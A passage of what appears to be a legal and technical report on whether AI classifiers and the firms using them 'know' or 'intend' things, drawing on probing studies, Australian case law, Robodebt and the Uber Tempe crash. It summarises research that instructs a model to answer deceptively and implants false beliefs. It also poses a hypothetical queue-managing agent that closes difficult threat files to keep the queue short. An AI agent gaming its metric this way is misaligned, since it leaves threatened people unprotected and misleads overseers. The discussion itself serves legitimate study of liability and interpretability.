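Even a probe with low accuracy should be compared with a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". A classifier that saw only the wording got every test sentence wrong, presumably because the number patterns that make one kind of sentence true make the other false. The probe on a 13-billion-parameter model did little better, at 7% accuracy. The probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached 55%, which is close to chance but far better than the wording alone could achieve.

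### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can be accurate, coherent and uniform while reading something that has no effect on the model's output. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this can happen because the probe may detect a feature that merely accompanies the property, or because later layers may never use the information the probe reads. To test for use, researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes as it would with a change of belief.

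In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also among the top features in the other.

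Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features on both lists meet the standard of use to some extent, while most of what the probe relied on does so only weakly. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, regardless of the facts.

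Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, provide different evidence of use. They shifted a model's representation of a premise along a truth direction and checked whether this changed its representation of a related conclusion. Their results suggest that these directions play some part in the model's inferences. But text that should have been irrelevant to a statement's truth also often affected the probes' readings, which counts against coherence.

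A single state may not meet all four standards. When Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 8B's activations along truth directions specific to one subject, the odds of the right answer over a wrong one rose by about 5% on average, but shifting them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. The model may therefore not use the general direction to answer, even though that direction is the most useful for reading truth across subjects. However, the test used only factual questions, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which may explain some of the difference.

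An auditor who relies only on probes could also miss activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from some activations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

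### Testing probes with implanted facts

Researchers rarely know what a model believes before they probe it, so some implant a belief and check whether their tests find it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes should bake at 450°F, not 350°F, and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights, and further training on about 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true.

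They then measured what they call belief depth by checking whether the model applied the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it defended the fact in a debate with another model, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. Direct edits mostly failed. Prompting worked well on the related tasks, and an ordinary truth probe classified most of the prompted facts as true, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Training on documents produced more durable beliefs, except about facts that contradicted basic science. One trained model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

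The prompting result suggests that a truth probe can't be relied on to detect belief. The probe's reading can change because the model is going along with its instructions, as it might when playing a character who thinks the Earth is flat. The debate revealed a difference that the ordinary probe did not detect.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every one about events after the model's original training data ended. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a statement. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe partly measured how normal a statement seemed, and their invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

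Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3 8B, to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions, the rate at which it acted on a new false fact without mentioning the prompt as the source rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on ten thousand other facts. They also used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic describes as finding the internal pattern that makes a model more likely to output a given word later. False facts activated the patterns for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model, but in the trained model they did so no more than true facts did. However, the trained model abandoned its facts more easily under pressure than models that had each been trained on a single fact.

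Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt, even in its written reasoning. This raised the model's score, but they warn that training a model against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. An auditor should therefore find out whether the developer trained its system against the test the auditor plans to use.

### Information that a system contains but doesn't act on

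In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to threat screening. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, 400 messages and case descriptions about patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. The model's written responses identified 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on one of its inner layers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

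That figure is hard to defend because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, which measures ranking rather than the share of hazards caught at a particular threshold. The detection rate was also too low because the program that read the responses missed some suitable advice. With a better program, the rate rose to 73%.

The probe may also have learned to detect where a case came from rather than whether it was dangerous. One of the researchers, a doctor, wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, of which 188 out of 200 were harmless. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would flag 92% of the hazards and correctly pass 73% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The study therefore shows that the model held information correlated with hazards, but not that it had recognised nearly all of them.

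Attempts to make the model use this information mostly failed. Amplifying the 20 features most associated with hazards changed none of its classifications. At ordinary strength, shifting its activations towards those of correctly identified hazards worked no better than shifting them in a random direction. At ten times that strength, the shift corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but reversed 4 of 65 correct classifications. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers may compensate for changes to a single layer, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that the model never uses the information, though it doesn't support the claim that it does.

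*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. Information about danger was present in the model's early layers but faded in the deeper ones, and the paper attributes the unsafe answers to a failure to act on that information. The evidence is weaker because the best probe was right only 64.5% of the time.

These studies show why a system that contains information has not necessarily acted on it. Any system that reads a threatening message contains information about the threat, because it contains the message. A powerful enough probe could detect the threat even if the system had only stored the text.

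### A threat that the final score misses

Suppose the messaging service's classifier gives a second account a score of 0.12. The account never enters the queue, and its holder also attacks someone. Auditors then train a probe on one of the classifier's inner layers. The probe separates threats from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.97 and gives this account a score of 0.96. A lawyer for the victim argues that the classifier knew about the threat all along.

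The auditors can test this by removing the signal that the probe reads and recalculating the score. Suppose the classifier's last step combines a threat signal t with a signal g for talk about video games:

z = −3 + 4t − 3g

If both signals equal 1 for this account, z is −2, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.12. Without the threat signal, z falls to −6 and the score to 0.002. The classifier used the threat signal, but the gaming signal outweighed it. The classifier is comparable to a person who notices violent language but decides it is about a game, and so doesn't believe there is a threat.

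Alternatively, the last step might ignore t. Removing the signal would then leave the score at 0.12 and would not affect any other account. The threat would be present in the inner layer but unused, so it would fail the representational criterion. In both versions, the probe's 0.96 is correct, but the lawyer's conclusion doesn't follow.

The original account, which scored 0.93, provides a better case for attributing belief to the classifier. Auditors might find that removing the threat signal lowers the score below 0.90, and that the signal stays the same under paraphrase but disappears when the message becomes "I would never hurt her". The classifier would then have a state that carries the content and produces the flag. The maker's disclaimer would be harder to defend on this criterion than on the behavioural one. Uniformity would still help little, because a classifier that handles only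 one subject gives auditors almost nothing to compare.

For liability, the probe may matter more as evidence about the maker than about the classifier. If an inexpensive probe could have caught the second account, a court might ask whether a reasonable maker would have added one. Basu and colleagues propose using probes this way, as independent monitors that refer doubtful cases to a person. The negligence argument doesn't require the classifier to have known anything, but it depends on whether the maker could have built the probe before the attack with the labels it had then. If the maker's engineers had already run such a probe and read the results, their messages about it could be evidence that they had actual knowledge.

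### What a court or regulator would need

To build this kind of evidence, an expert needs the weights of the version that produced the logged score, the exact input, and permission to alter activations and run the system again. The score alone isn't enough. Usually only the maker can provide all of this, so a court would have to order disclosure, perhaps under confidentiality terms, and a regulator would need legal power to demand it. The other side's expert needs the same access to check the result.

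In US federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and how widely specialists accept it. An expert who relies on a probe should give its rates of false alarms and misses at the threshold used, on messages like those in dispute, because the probe's AUROC does not provide the error rate the judge needs.

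Even those rates would show only how well the probe detects threats. To claim that the classifier believed there was a threat, the expert would need to know how often the probe indicates a belief that isn't there, and no set of messages is labeled with what a classifier believed. The nearest substitute is to test probes on facts implanted in a model, and in that test an ordinary truth probe classified prompted facts as true even though the model soon abandoned them. For now, an expert can responsibly testify that a layer contained certain information and that removing it changed the output by a measured amount, but the method does not support testimony that the system "knew" something.

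Cross-examination matters because the expert makes many choices that can make the result look better. Basu and colleagues trained probes on all 28 layers of their model and highlighted the best one, although every layer scored above 0.95. Bhandari and colleagues chose a layer using one set of questions and kept it for all later tests, which guards better against picking a lucky result. A lawyer could ask who labelled the training messages and whether they did so before or after the attack. The lawyer could also ask how well a classifier given only the wording would have done, and whether removing a random direction had the same effect.

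Regulators can require some of this evidence before any harm occurs. Basu and colleagues note that, under the European Union's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They argue that regulators should ask for evidence that tools for inspecting a model help people find and correct its errors. The maker of the messaging classifier could meet that demand by running the probe alongside the final score on past accounts. It could then report how many real threats the probe added to the queue and how many extra harmless files reviewers had to read.

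## Attributing knowledge from the role a score plays in an organisation

Suppose three messaging services run the same classifier, and it gives the same account a score of 0.93 at each. One service stores the score in a log that nobody reads, another uses it to block the account automatically, and the third sends the file to a reviewer, who opens it. It seems natural to say that only the third service knew about the threat. Behavioural and representational tests would give the same answer for all three, because the classifier's weights and internal activity are identical and the difference lies entirely outside it.

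The functional criterion accounts for this because it depends on whether a state links evidence to action the way belief or knowledge does. The idea comes from functionalism, the view that a belief is defined by its causes and effects. Seeing dark clouds produces a belief that it will rain, and the belief leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. It doesn't matter what the state is made of, so a pattern of neurons, a database entry or a file passed between colleagues could qualify. The representational criterion covers only whether a system uses a state to produce its own outputs, while the functional criterion also covers what people and other programs do with the score.

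### One score in three organisations

At the service that only logs the score, the number still depends on evidence, since different messages would have produced a different one. But the service would have done nothing differently if it had logged 0.02 instead. By the functional criterion, it has a record of a high score but no belief about the account.

Automatic blocking connects the score to only one action. Someone who believes that a named person is about to be attacked might call the police, warn the victim or ask a colleague whether the threat is a joke, depending on the circumstances. The blocking program acts at 0.90 and does nothing at 0.89. Because blocking responds to breaches of the service's rules, it supports saying that the service registered a breach, but it gives little support to the claim that the service believed an attack was coming.

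When a reviewer reads the file, the score's only role is to prompt that reading, and the reviewer holds the belief. The reviewer can combine it with other things they know, such as an earlier complaint from the victim, and call the police.

In the original case, the score entered a review queue but nobody opened the file. Functionalists could disagree about whether this counts as knowledge, because a state's role can mean what it did on this occasion or what states of its kind normally do. A man who forgets to send his sister a birthday card still knows when her birthday is. If reviewers usually open flags within a day and missed this one, there is some reason to say that the service had the information and neglected it. If nobody has opened the queue for months, it functions only as a log. An auditor can tell which is the case by checking how many flags staff opened, how quickly, and how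 often they then acted.

### Whether to judge the model, the product or the firm

The answer also depends on whether the auditor is judging the model, the product or the firm. The model is only the classifier, which outputs a number and takes no action, so on the functional criterion it can hardly believe anything. The product adds the threshold, the queue and any blocking program, which together can link evidence to action without a person. The firm adds the reviewers, managers, budgets and policies.

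An auditor checking a classifier's accuracy has to judge the model. A court deciding who must pay normally has to judge the firm, because the firm is a legal person and the software is not. Mistakes arise when someone uses evidence about one to draw a conclusion about another. The maker's statement that its classifier believes nothing may be true of the model, but it does not settle whether the service knew about the threat. Nor does finding a representation of the threat inside the model.

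The messaging case also involves two firms, the messaging service and the classifier's maker. If the classifier runs on the service's computers and the maker never receives the scores, the 0.93 score plays no role in the maker's organisation. If the maker runs the classifier on its own servers and its staff monitor high scores, the same score could give both companies knowledge.

### Systems intentionality

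To decide what a company knew or intended, courts have traditionally looked for a person, often a director or senior officer, whose knowledge they can treat as the company's. This works badly when knowledge is spread across teams or when software carries out most of the work. The Australian law professor Elise Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, sets out an alternative called systems intentionality, which locates a company's state of mind in the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. On this view, the systems reveal the company's intentions and are also what those intentions consist of.

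Bant illustrates the idea with a cook. Anyone watching a cook follow a cake recipe can tell that the cook means to bake a cake and knows what the recipe requires, even if a food processor does the mixing. If pancakes come out instead, the cook might say it was a mistake, but that becomes hard to believe once the cook has made pancakes many times without changing anything.

Under the model, the starting assumption is that a company intends the conduct its systems carry out. A court decides separately, from the system's features, whether the company also intended a particular result. The company also counts as knowing the features its system needs to work. If it claims a mistake, it has to prove one. Actual practice matters more than written policy, and steps the company left out or removed count as part of the design. The private thoughts of an employee who merely follows the procedure usually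 don't matter.

Suppose the messaging service set up its queue but left it unstaffed for months. Under systems intentionality, a court would treat the lack of reviewers as the service's choice, whatever its published safety policy promised, unless the service could prove otherwise. Some failures are genuine errors. In a 2022 case against AMP, an Australian financial company, the Federal Court accepted that a coding error had caused AMP to charge fees for services it did not provide. But AMP's failure to notice and correct the error added to its blame.

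### What the High Court of Australia decided

Bant's model came before Australia's highest court, the High Court, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company ran Captain Cook College, which sold online diploma courses. The federal government paid the fees directly to the College, and each student owed the government the fee plus 20% once a withdrawal deadline passed. Recruiters earned commission when students stayed enrolled past the deadline, so they had a reason to enrol people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course.

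The College had two safeguards. Its staff phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the recruiter would not be present. It also withdrew students before the deadline if they were inactive online and staff couldn't reach them. Recruiters complained that enrolment was difficult, and enrolments fell. On 7 September 2015 the College began letting recruiters start the call while with the applicant, and it stopped withdrawing inactive students.

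| | About ten months before the change | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments past the first deadline with no login to the course | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Fees claimed and kept | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

The regulator alleged that this was unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits. The College replied that it had only increased a risk, which could not be unconscionable unless it intended the recruiters to misbehave. All seven judges rejected its appeal, in six separate judgments, according to Hearsay's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*.

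Justice Gordon relied directly on Bant's work. She wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems", and that running a system often implies knowing certain things. A predatory business model, for example, makes money only if there are vulnerable customers to exploit. The evidence she listed as useful includes staff scripts, pay criteria and "default settings on automated programs". The College had removed controls that it knew protected students, and had done so to increase its profit. Justice Gordon held that the Court could and should infer from this design that the College intended that end.

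Justice Edelman took a similar position, which he called "systems liability". As Bant reports, he held that the law can treat a company as acting and intending as though its system were a natural person, so nobody has to find a responsible employee first. He expressly included automated processes, but he described systems built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Bant objects that this wording could let a company escape responsibility for a long-standing practice by showing that its senior officers did not know about it. Justice Gordon accepted that a system can develop through practice, so her reasoning would apply if the messaging service's reviewers had fallen into the habit of closing flags in bulk, whereas Justice Edelman's might not.

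Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot reached the same result without the model. They held that a court may consider risks that were reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the company intended the harm. They also found "risk" too weak a word, since the College knew that recruiter misconduct was already common. They accepted that intending misconduct differs from intending to profit where misconduct is happening, but the difference did not help the College.

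How much support the model has therefore depends on the remaining judges. Bant considers it arguable that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed Justice Gordon's analysis. Together with Justice Edelman, that would make four of the seven judges, but Bant describes the Court's endorsement as partial. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reads the case more broadly, as clarifying that courts can attribute intentions to a company directly from its systems "in an appropriate case".

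The narrower reading is safer for cases about AI. The trial judge found that key staff knew about both recruiter misconduct and unsuitable enrolments, so the Court did not have to decide whether a company knows something that only its software has recorded. The statute also lets a court condemn a "system of conduct" without identifying anyone it harmed, but a claim that a service knew about a particular account needs more than proof of such a system.

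### Robodebt as a test

Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* applies the model to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would have an annual income of A$26,000. Robodebt would average this to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and could then demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to. Officials had previously used averages mainly as a starting point for further checks. Robodebt removed the human check and left recipients to disprove the debt, often with pay records from years earlier.

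Ministers later said they had not understood the scheme or that officials had not fully briefed them, and senior officials also claimed ignorance. In a class action, Justice Murphy distinguished between proving that ministers and officials should have known averaging was unreliable and proving that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The government settled in November 2020 without accepting liability.

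Bant asks instead what the government knew as an organisation. It chose an automated scheme that used averages to calculate the debts of welfare recipients, some of whom would inevitably have unstable incomes. Using averages for this group guaranteed false debts, so on this model the government knew that it would issue them. Bant adds that the government was reckless because it ran the scheme deliberately, could foresee the harm and had no reasonable justification for continuing. Bant also argues that the scheme's real purpose was to raise revenue. This analysis is a thought experiment, and no court has made these findings against the government.

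The argument about knowledge is persuasive because simple arithmetic was enough to reveal the flaw, and the government kept receiving evidence of it. Tribunals reduced or cancelled debts, but their rulings stayed unpublished because the government never appealed them. The argument about purpose is weaker. Bant infers that the aim was revenue largely because the scheme could not achieve its stated aim of paying people correctly. But officials who wrongly believed most of the debts were real could have built the same scheme. In such a case, the outcome may depend on the rule that an organisation must prove its own mistake.

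Even the stronger argument establishes only general knowledge. It can show that the government knew some debts would be false, but not that it knew a particular person's debt was. Likewise, the messaging service could know that its queue held real threats without knowing that the account that scored 0.93 was one of them.

### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier's model, which scores a procedure by its efficiency and error rate, applies to particular facts. It builds on a theory by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a mind can extend to objects outside the body, such as a notebook. Perrier treats a company's databases and AI tools as part of the company's mind in this sense.

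A procedure for establishing a fact may involve retrieving information, generating text from it and verifying the result. Each step has an error rate, and if the errors are independent the total error rate is:

ε = 1 − (1 − ε_retrieval)(1 − ε_generation)(1 − ε_verification)

The procedure's score also depends on its expected time T, compared with a reference time τ that suits the legal context:

s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

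The company's organisational knowledge score for the fact is the highest s of any procedure available to it. A court would compare this score with the legal threshold, θ.

Suppose the messaging service's procedure is that the classifier flags an account and a reviewer reads its file. The classifier misses 10% of real threats, reviewers misjudge 5% of the files they read, and no step generates text. False alarms don't count as retrieval errors here, because the reviewer can discard them. The total error rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.145. If reading a file takes 5 minutes and the reference time is an hour, the score is 0.855 / (1 + 5/60), or about 0.79, which is above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in simulations.

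The legal result depends on what the company did with the procedure:

| Legal category | Perrier's condition | Example at the messaging service |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a procedure whose score, cautiously estimated, reaches the threshold | A reviewer reads the file and confirms the threat |
| Constructive knowledge | An available procedure would have reached the threshold, but the company didn't run it | The file waits unread |
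| Wilful blindness | The company thought the fact highly probable and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable check | A manager who suspects the user tells staff not to open the file |
| Recklessness | The company relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable | The service stops human review and relies on scores that its own tests found to be badly wrong |
| Negligence | The company failed to build a reasonable capacity to find such facts | The service never sets up a review process |

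The choice of reference time can decide the outcome. In one of Perrier's simulations, two invented companies searched the same 62 documents for the same fact, and neither made an error. The company using keyword search took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, below the threshold of 0.7, while the one using AI tools took 2.06 seconds and passed with 0.83. These scores fit a reference time of about ten seconds. With a reference time of an hour, both companies would score above 0.99. A four-second delay rarely matters to what a company ought to know, so a court would have to justify the reference time before relying on the score.

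The model also differs from the functional criterion in leaving out what the company does with a result. In one of Perrier's examples, a medical device maker's monitoring software finds a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted rate. Perrier says the company then has actual knowledge of a potential defect, and does not require anyone to have read the result. Under the functional criterion, the finding would also need a working connection to action, such as an alert that normally leads engineers to investigate.

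### Legal intention without legal personhood

Bant regards automated systems as tools with no autonomy. This view is easy to accept for a program that divides income by 26, but harder for a language-model agent that chooses its own steps. Courts can consider what the agent's builders knew, as they considered the programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*, but perhaps nobody planned the step that caused the harm.

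Gervais and Nay propose that the law treat some AI conduct as intentional for specific purposes and attribute it to the humans or companies behind the system. They call such AIs phantom agents because the systems affect people's legal rights but cannot themselves be responsible. Legal intent, they argue, has never been simply a matter of someone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller claimed to have signed as a joke, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes also recognise contracts that software makes without human review, and treat the decision to use the software as the source of intent.

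Gervais and Nay also report two experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing their goals through a series of failures and developed negotiating strategies that nobody had explicitly programmed. The experiments show why an agent's conduct can differ from its instructions, but Gervais and Nay still need rules of attribution to determine who should answer for the difference.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use an AI system's features as evidence about people. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They also use an Operational Agency Graph to map how the developer, the company using the system, its users and any other AI systems contributed to a harm. They aim to divide responsibility among the humans and organisations, not to decide that the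 AI itself had a guilty mind.

Suppose the messaging service replaces its classifier with an agent that manages the queue, and the agent starts closing difficult files to keep the queue short. Under Gervais and Nay's proposal, a court could treat the closures as intentional conduct and attribute them to the service. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court ask who rewarded the agent for a short queue, whether the agent had predicted harm from closing files, and whether any safeguard required human approval. Their proxies are most informative when someone chose the feature being examined. If the agent learned in training to close difficult files without anyone intending it, that behaviour is poor evidence of human intent, though it may still show that the developer tested the agent badly.

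### Whether companies would know too much

Under the functional criterion, a messaging service does not know the content of every message its users send just because it stores them all. Storage alone, as with the unread log, does not connect a message to any decision, and no company could act on every message. This is a good answer to critics who could object that the functional approach attributes far too much knowledge to companies.

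The objection has more force against Perrier's model, in which faster search expands what a company counts as knowing. In the simulations, raising the number of documents from 60 to 1,000 increased the keyword search time from about 6 seconds to more than 100 but barely slowed the AI-assisted search. Perrier argues that the law should require more of companies that can find facts quickly. But a fast search helps only if someone has a reason to run it. The service could have checked the attacker's messages in seconds, but without the flag it had no reason to single out that account among a million. Courts could address this by requiring a warning sign before they treat a searchable fact as constructive knowledge.

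### Whether companies would keep fewer records

If records and working systems can prove knowledge, companies have a reason to keep fewer of them. Systems intentionality partly addresses this, because removing a safeguard is evidence too. In *Productivity Partners*, the changes to the phone calls and withdrawals were central to the case against the College. This works less well against a company that never had the safeguard, since there is no earlier system to compare. A legal duty to keep records would deal with such companies more directly.

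Perrier's model creates a similar incentive, in this case to test less. It establishes actual knowledge using cautious error rates, which are higher when a company has less test data. If the messaging service had tested each step on 1,000 files, one of Perrier's statistical bounds (at 95% confidence) would raise the error rates from 10% and 5% to 13.9% and 8.9%, and the score would be 0.72. With only 400 test files for each step, the score would be 0.69, just below the threshold. The service would have avoided actual knowledge by testing less, although a reviewer who had read the threat would know about it.

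An understaffed queue has the same effect if T includes waiting time. A three-hour wait would reduce the original score from 0.79 to 0.21. Perrier would treat inadequate testing as a sign of recklessness and a poor information system as a sign of negligence, so the company could still be at fault. But both are less serious than knowledge, so the company would have gained by being careless. A court could remove this incentive for carelessness by using the score only to support a finding of knowledge, never to rebut direct evidence that someone knew.

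### Whether individuals would escape blame

Blaming the system could also help its designers avoid blame. A manager might say that the company's processes failed and no individual was responsible. Bant replies that organisational fault adds to individual fault rather than replacing it. Individuals can still be liable for breaching their own duties or for taking part in the organisation's wrongdoing.

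*Productivity Partners* supports this reply. Blake Wills, chief operating officer of the College's parent company and for a time the College's acting chief executive, was also found liable for being "knowingly concerned" in the College's conduct. The High Court of Australia required proof that he personally knew the essential facts, but not that he knew they amounted to unconscionable conduct. It also restored the trial judge's finding that his involvement began on 7 September 2015, when the safeguards changed, rather than in November, when he became acting chief executive.

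Robodebt is less reassuring. According to Bant, an official taskforce found that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in all, but only four faced sanctions. The agency heads responsible for multiple breaches faced none because they no longer held their posts. The taskforce had identified the individuals and what they had done, so those who escaped sanction did so because of the limits of the disciplinary process.

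## Foresight and intent

The arguments about Robodebt and the unread queue concerned facts that already existed, such as a false debt or a threat in a message. Many rules ask instead whether someone foresaw a result, or acted in order to bring it about. When software makes predictions, "foreseen" can mean three things:

- The system forecast the harm.
- The system's makers predicted that it would fail in this way.
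- A reasonable maker would have predicted the failure, whether or not this one did.

A system's forecast is evidence, but it isn't the mental state of anyone a court can hold liable. The makers' actual predictions matter for intent, knowledge and recklessness, while negligence depends on what a reasonable maker would have predicted. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much the system's forecast, the makers' predictions and a reasonable maker's predictions can differ.

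### What the car forecast in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and obtained the system's data from Uber.

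The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicycle. Its prediction of her path depended on the label. The system generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

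The system also predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car then treated Herzberg as a new object and could not use her previous movement to predict a collision.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the investigators' report quoted by Streetsblog California (2019). Even a correct classification might not have been enough, since WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's fuller account, the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could predict a crossing from their speed if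 it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, increasing by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. For such emergencies, Uber had programmed "action suppression", a one-second delay in braking while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, but not brake hard to reduce the impact.

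Within Uber's limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph. A correct forecast at any point in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room. The system had the information for that forecast but did not make it, so a lawyer could correctly argue that the car "saw her for 5.6 seconds" but not that it foresaw the collision.

### What Uber predicted, and what it should have predicted

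Uber expected its system to fail sometimes, so it put an operator in the car and relied on her in emergencies. It also removed other safeguards by turning off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and, in autumn 2017, going from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed "the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations.

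Expecting occasional failures is different from predicting that the system would lose a pedestrian's track by relabelling her. A court would need evidence such as test results, bug reports or messages between engineers to find that anyone at Uber predicted this.

There is a stronger case that a reasonable maker would have predicted it. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and the median beside the crash site had a brick path across it and four signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in the area in one day, though a nearby musical event probably raised the figure. However, the area had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in the previous ten years.

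Uber later changed its software to keep an object's track when its label changed and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This suggests that a fix was feasible, but not that Uber was negligent not to have it earlier. US federal courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of negligence, although they may admit them to show feasibility if the defendant disputes it.

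Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula that shows why the choice between these kinds of foresight matters. Blame for a harm starts from how much more likely the chosen action a made it than an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′))

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then reduce the blame if the alternative would have been costly. The probabilities need not be the ones the person held. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading a warning about patients with a heart condition, and a patient dies. Suppose the doctor thought the drug carried no risk, but the warning put the risk of death at 10%. Then δ for prescribing rather than not prescribing is 0 on the doctor's own probabilities and 0.10 on the ones the doctor should have had. They would use the second figure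 for blame, but for intent they use the person's own beliefs.

### Four kinds of intent

Lawyers distinguish several kinds of intent. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) draws mainly on English criminal law to restate four of these kinds so that they could apply to software as well as people.

- **Direct intent:** the agent could have acted otherwise, is able to observe the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it.
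- **Means-end intent:** the result is a necessary step towards something the agent directly intends.
- **Oblique intent:** the result is a side effect that the agent considers almost certain, either because of the action itself or if its aim succeeds.
- **Ulterior intent:** the agent is committed to acting in a certain way if a foreseeable situation arises, and would then intend the result directly or obliquely.

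Ashton's main example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He directly intends to get the payout. The explosion is a means to that end, and the passengers' deaths are a side effect that he obliquely intends. Even if he knows that the bomb has only a 10% chance of working, he still obliquely intends the deaths, because they are almost certain if his plan succeeds. If undercover police had sold him a fake bomb, his intent would be the same, because it depends on what he believed.

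Ulterior intent may be easier to prove for software than for people, because a program that no longer learns is arguably already committed to what it will do in each situation. If a trading program's fixed rules make it place fake orders whenever the market is quiet, it would have ulterior intent from its release, even if the market has not yet been quiet.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad. It allows a court to find that an agent aimed at a result either because the agent wanted it or because the agent had another option that was less likely to cause it. The second test is meant for cases such as a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head and denies meaning any harm. But under this test the bomber also directly intended the passengers' deaths, because he could have left his bomb at home, and oblique intent would have almost nothing left to cover. A commuter who drives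 instead of taking the train would directly intend any crash that he foresaw as possible. Ashton recognises a related problem, that a very safe autonomous car might never leave the garage. The existence of a safer option is better treated as evidence of an aim than as the aim itself.

### Whether the agent would have acted otherwise

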